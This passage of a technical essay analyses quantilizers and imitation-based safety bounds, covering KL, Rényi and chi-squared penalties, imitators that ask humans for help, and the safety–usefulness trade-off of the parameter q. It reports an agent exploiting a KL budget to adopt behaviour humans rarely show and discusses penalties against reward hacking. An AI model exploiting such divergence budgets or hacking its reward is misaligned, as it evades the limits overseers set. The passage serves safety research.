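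With a KL budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the imitator would do with a probability of only one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student. If they are right, the agent's KL divergence from real teachers was larger than its divergence from the imitator. They prove that this difference can be extreme. If the human never takes an action and the imitator takes it very rarely, a policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the human.

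A single draw at q = 0.01 allows much less selection than either budget, so the experiment doesn't show that such a quantilizer would fail. But three separate draws in one conversation would allow up to 13.8 nats. Adversarial training probably wouldn't have prevented the silence either, since the behavior was rare before the agent sought it out.

### Penalties on large ratios

One proposed repair trains an agent to maximize its score minus a penalty for departing from the base distribution. Taylor's post *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* uses a family of penalties with an adjustable order α. For an agent with distribution P, the divergence is

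D_α = (1/(α−1)) · log Σ P(a)^α p(a)^(1−α).

As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. As α goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio P(a)/p(a), and an agent trained with that penalty is approximately a quantilizer. When α is close to 0, the agent is nearly a maximizer, because it can put almost all its probability on the best action and avoid the penalty by spreading the rest over the base distribution.

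These penalties limit only how far the agent departs from the imitator. If the base distribution is a learned model of a person, as the post suggests it could be, the agent-to-imitator and imitator-to-human probability ratios multiply, and the factor K remains. Engineers could in principle limit K by applying the infinite-order penalty when training the imitator, because the infinite-order divergence between imitator and human is log K. But they would again need the human's probabilities for rare actions.

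Calculating the penalty also requires the probability of an output under both the agent and the base model. This is difficult for a language model that reasons before it answers, because the probability of an answer is a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to it.

Taylor's post also describes an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not the way a person does. Like Christiano's slow robot, it usually fails when it imitates the person, and so does a quantilizer based on that imitation unless q is very low. A lower-order penalty lets the agent solve the puzzles, but gives little assurance that it solves them the way a person would.

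The chi-squared divergence, which is closely related to the Rényi divergence of order 2, is a compromise. If the imitator's chi-squared divergence from the human is χ², and the human causes disasters at rate r, the imitator causes them at a rate of at most r + √(χ²r). With χ² = 0.01 and a human rate of one in a million, this bound is about one in 10,000, which a 0.01-quantilizer could raise to 1 percent. This guarantee is much better than total variation usually gives, but still 100 times worse than with a perfect imitator.

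In experiments in *Correlated Proxies*, a chi-squared penalty on visit frequencies often prevented reward hacking better than a KL penalty, probably because it punishes large ratios much more. When an action becomes a thousand times as likely, the logarithm in the KL penalty is only about 7, while the chi-squared penalty grows with the ratio itself. These experiments compared an optimizer with a policy that the researchers could sample freely. Controlling an imitator's distance from a person is harder, because each new sample of human behavior takes someone's time.

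### Imitators that ask for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitator that underestimates the human's probabilities on purpose. It keeps a set of plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them does. These minimums add up to less than 1 when the models disagree, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the human to choose.

Suppose three plausible models give plan A probabilities of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, and plan B the rest. The imitator picks A with probability 0.60 and B with probability 0.30, and asks for help the remaining 10 percent of the time. If one of the three models is correct, neither probability exceeds the human's. A quantilizer that selects from the imitator's own choices then has a ratio K of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11. This meets the ratio bound's requirement for rare actions as well as common ones. If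 the correct model assigns an action zero probability, the imitator does too.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tried this on a toy problem in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, with about half a million possible models of the agent. About 12,000 of the 32,768 time steps called for a recommendation, and the imitator asked for help 487 times on average. No client quit in 20 runs.

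The guarantee weakens over a long series of decisions. At each decision, the chance of an action, including when the human is asked to choose, can be up to 1 + θ times the human's, where θ is the chance of asking. If θ were 0.1 at each of 100 decisions, these factors could multiply to almost 14,000. The imitator asks less often as it learns, and events that are sufficiently unlikely for the human provably stay unlikely for the imitator. But the bound tightens only with a power of the logarithm of the event's rarity, so it gives little assurance about a disaster rate of one in a million.

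The method also assumes that the imitator's set of possible models includes a correct model of the human, which is unrealistic. The designer has to choose how many models to count as plausible, and exact calculation is impractical. Cohen and colleagues prove that using this imitator as a base would fix the problem they found, because a limit on KL divergence from the imitator would be at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the human. They suggest that several trained networks might stand in for the set of plausible models, but hesitate to recommend this where catastrophe is possible, because the networks might all miss the same possibility.

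### Changing when and how much to select

The order of imitation and selection affects the bound. Carey's quantilizers selected from the human demonstrations before imitating them. The factor 1/q then applies to the human's own behavior, and the imitator's error comes afterwards, so the expected cost is at most

(1/q) Σ h(a)c(a) + eC.

With the earlier numbers, this is 0.0001 + 0.005, or about half a percent, compared with 50 percent when selection follows imitation. Selecting before imitating would also work with adversarial imitation.

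This approach leaves little data to learn from. Carey had 3,835 demonstrations of the Hopper task, and a 0.01-quantilizer could learn from only about 38 of them. If the imitation error grows with the inverse square root of the number of demonstrations, using a hundredth of the data raises e from 0.005 to 0.05. The worst case is then about 5 percent, still a tenth of the worst case when selecting afterwards. But this approach can use only plans that people have already demonstrated, while a quantilizer that samples from an imitator can rank new plans for a new situation.

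Adding a safeguard after training can make an imitator perform worse. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (2022) gives an example in which the demonstrator always stays in one safe state. An unconstrained imitator occasionally leaves that state but soon returns. With a safety constraint added only at test time, the imitator leaves and never returns, and its total cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Quantilizing each step also changes an imitator after training and could have a similar effect if U gives low scores to the actions the imitator uses to recover.

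The simplest repair is to select less by raising q. With a human disaster rate of one in a million, the worst cases are:

| q | Disaster rate, perfect imitator | Disaster rate, e = 0.005 | Chance of a plan from the imitator's top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.000002 | 0.01 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.005 | 1% |

Raising q reduces usefulness at the same rate as it improves safety. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizing brings little net advantage for this reason, and that using a larger model might be a more efficient way to get better plans than drawing many samples. A commenter on the post considers the trade-off less important than whether the training distribution is safe. The table supports the commenter's view, at least in the worst case. Even at q = 1, where there is no selection, the flawed imitator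 can cause 5,000 times as many disasters as the human. An engineer who can accept one disaster in a thousand attempts can't guarantee that rate by raising q, and has to find a better imitator or show that the current one's errors aren't disastrous.
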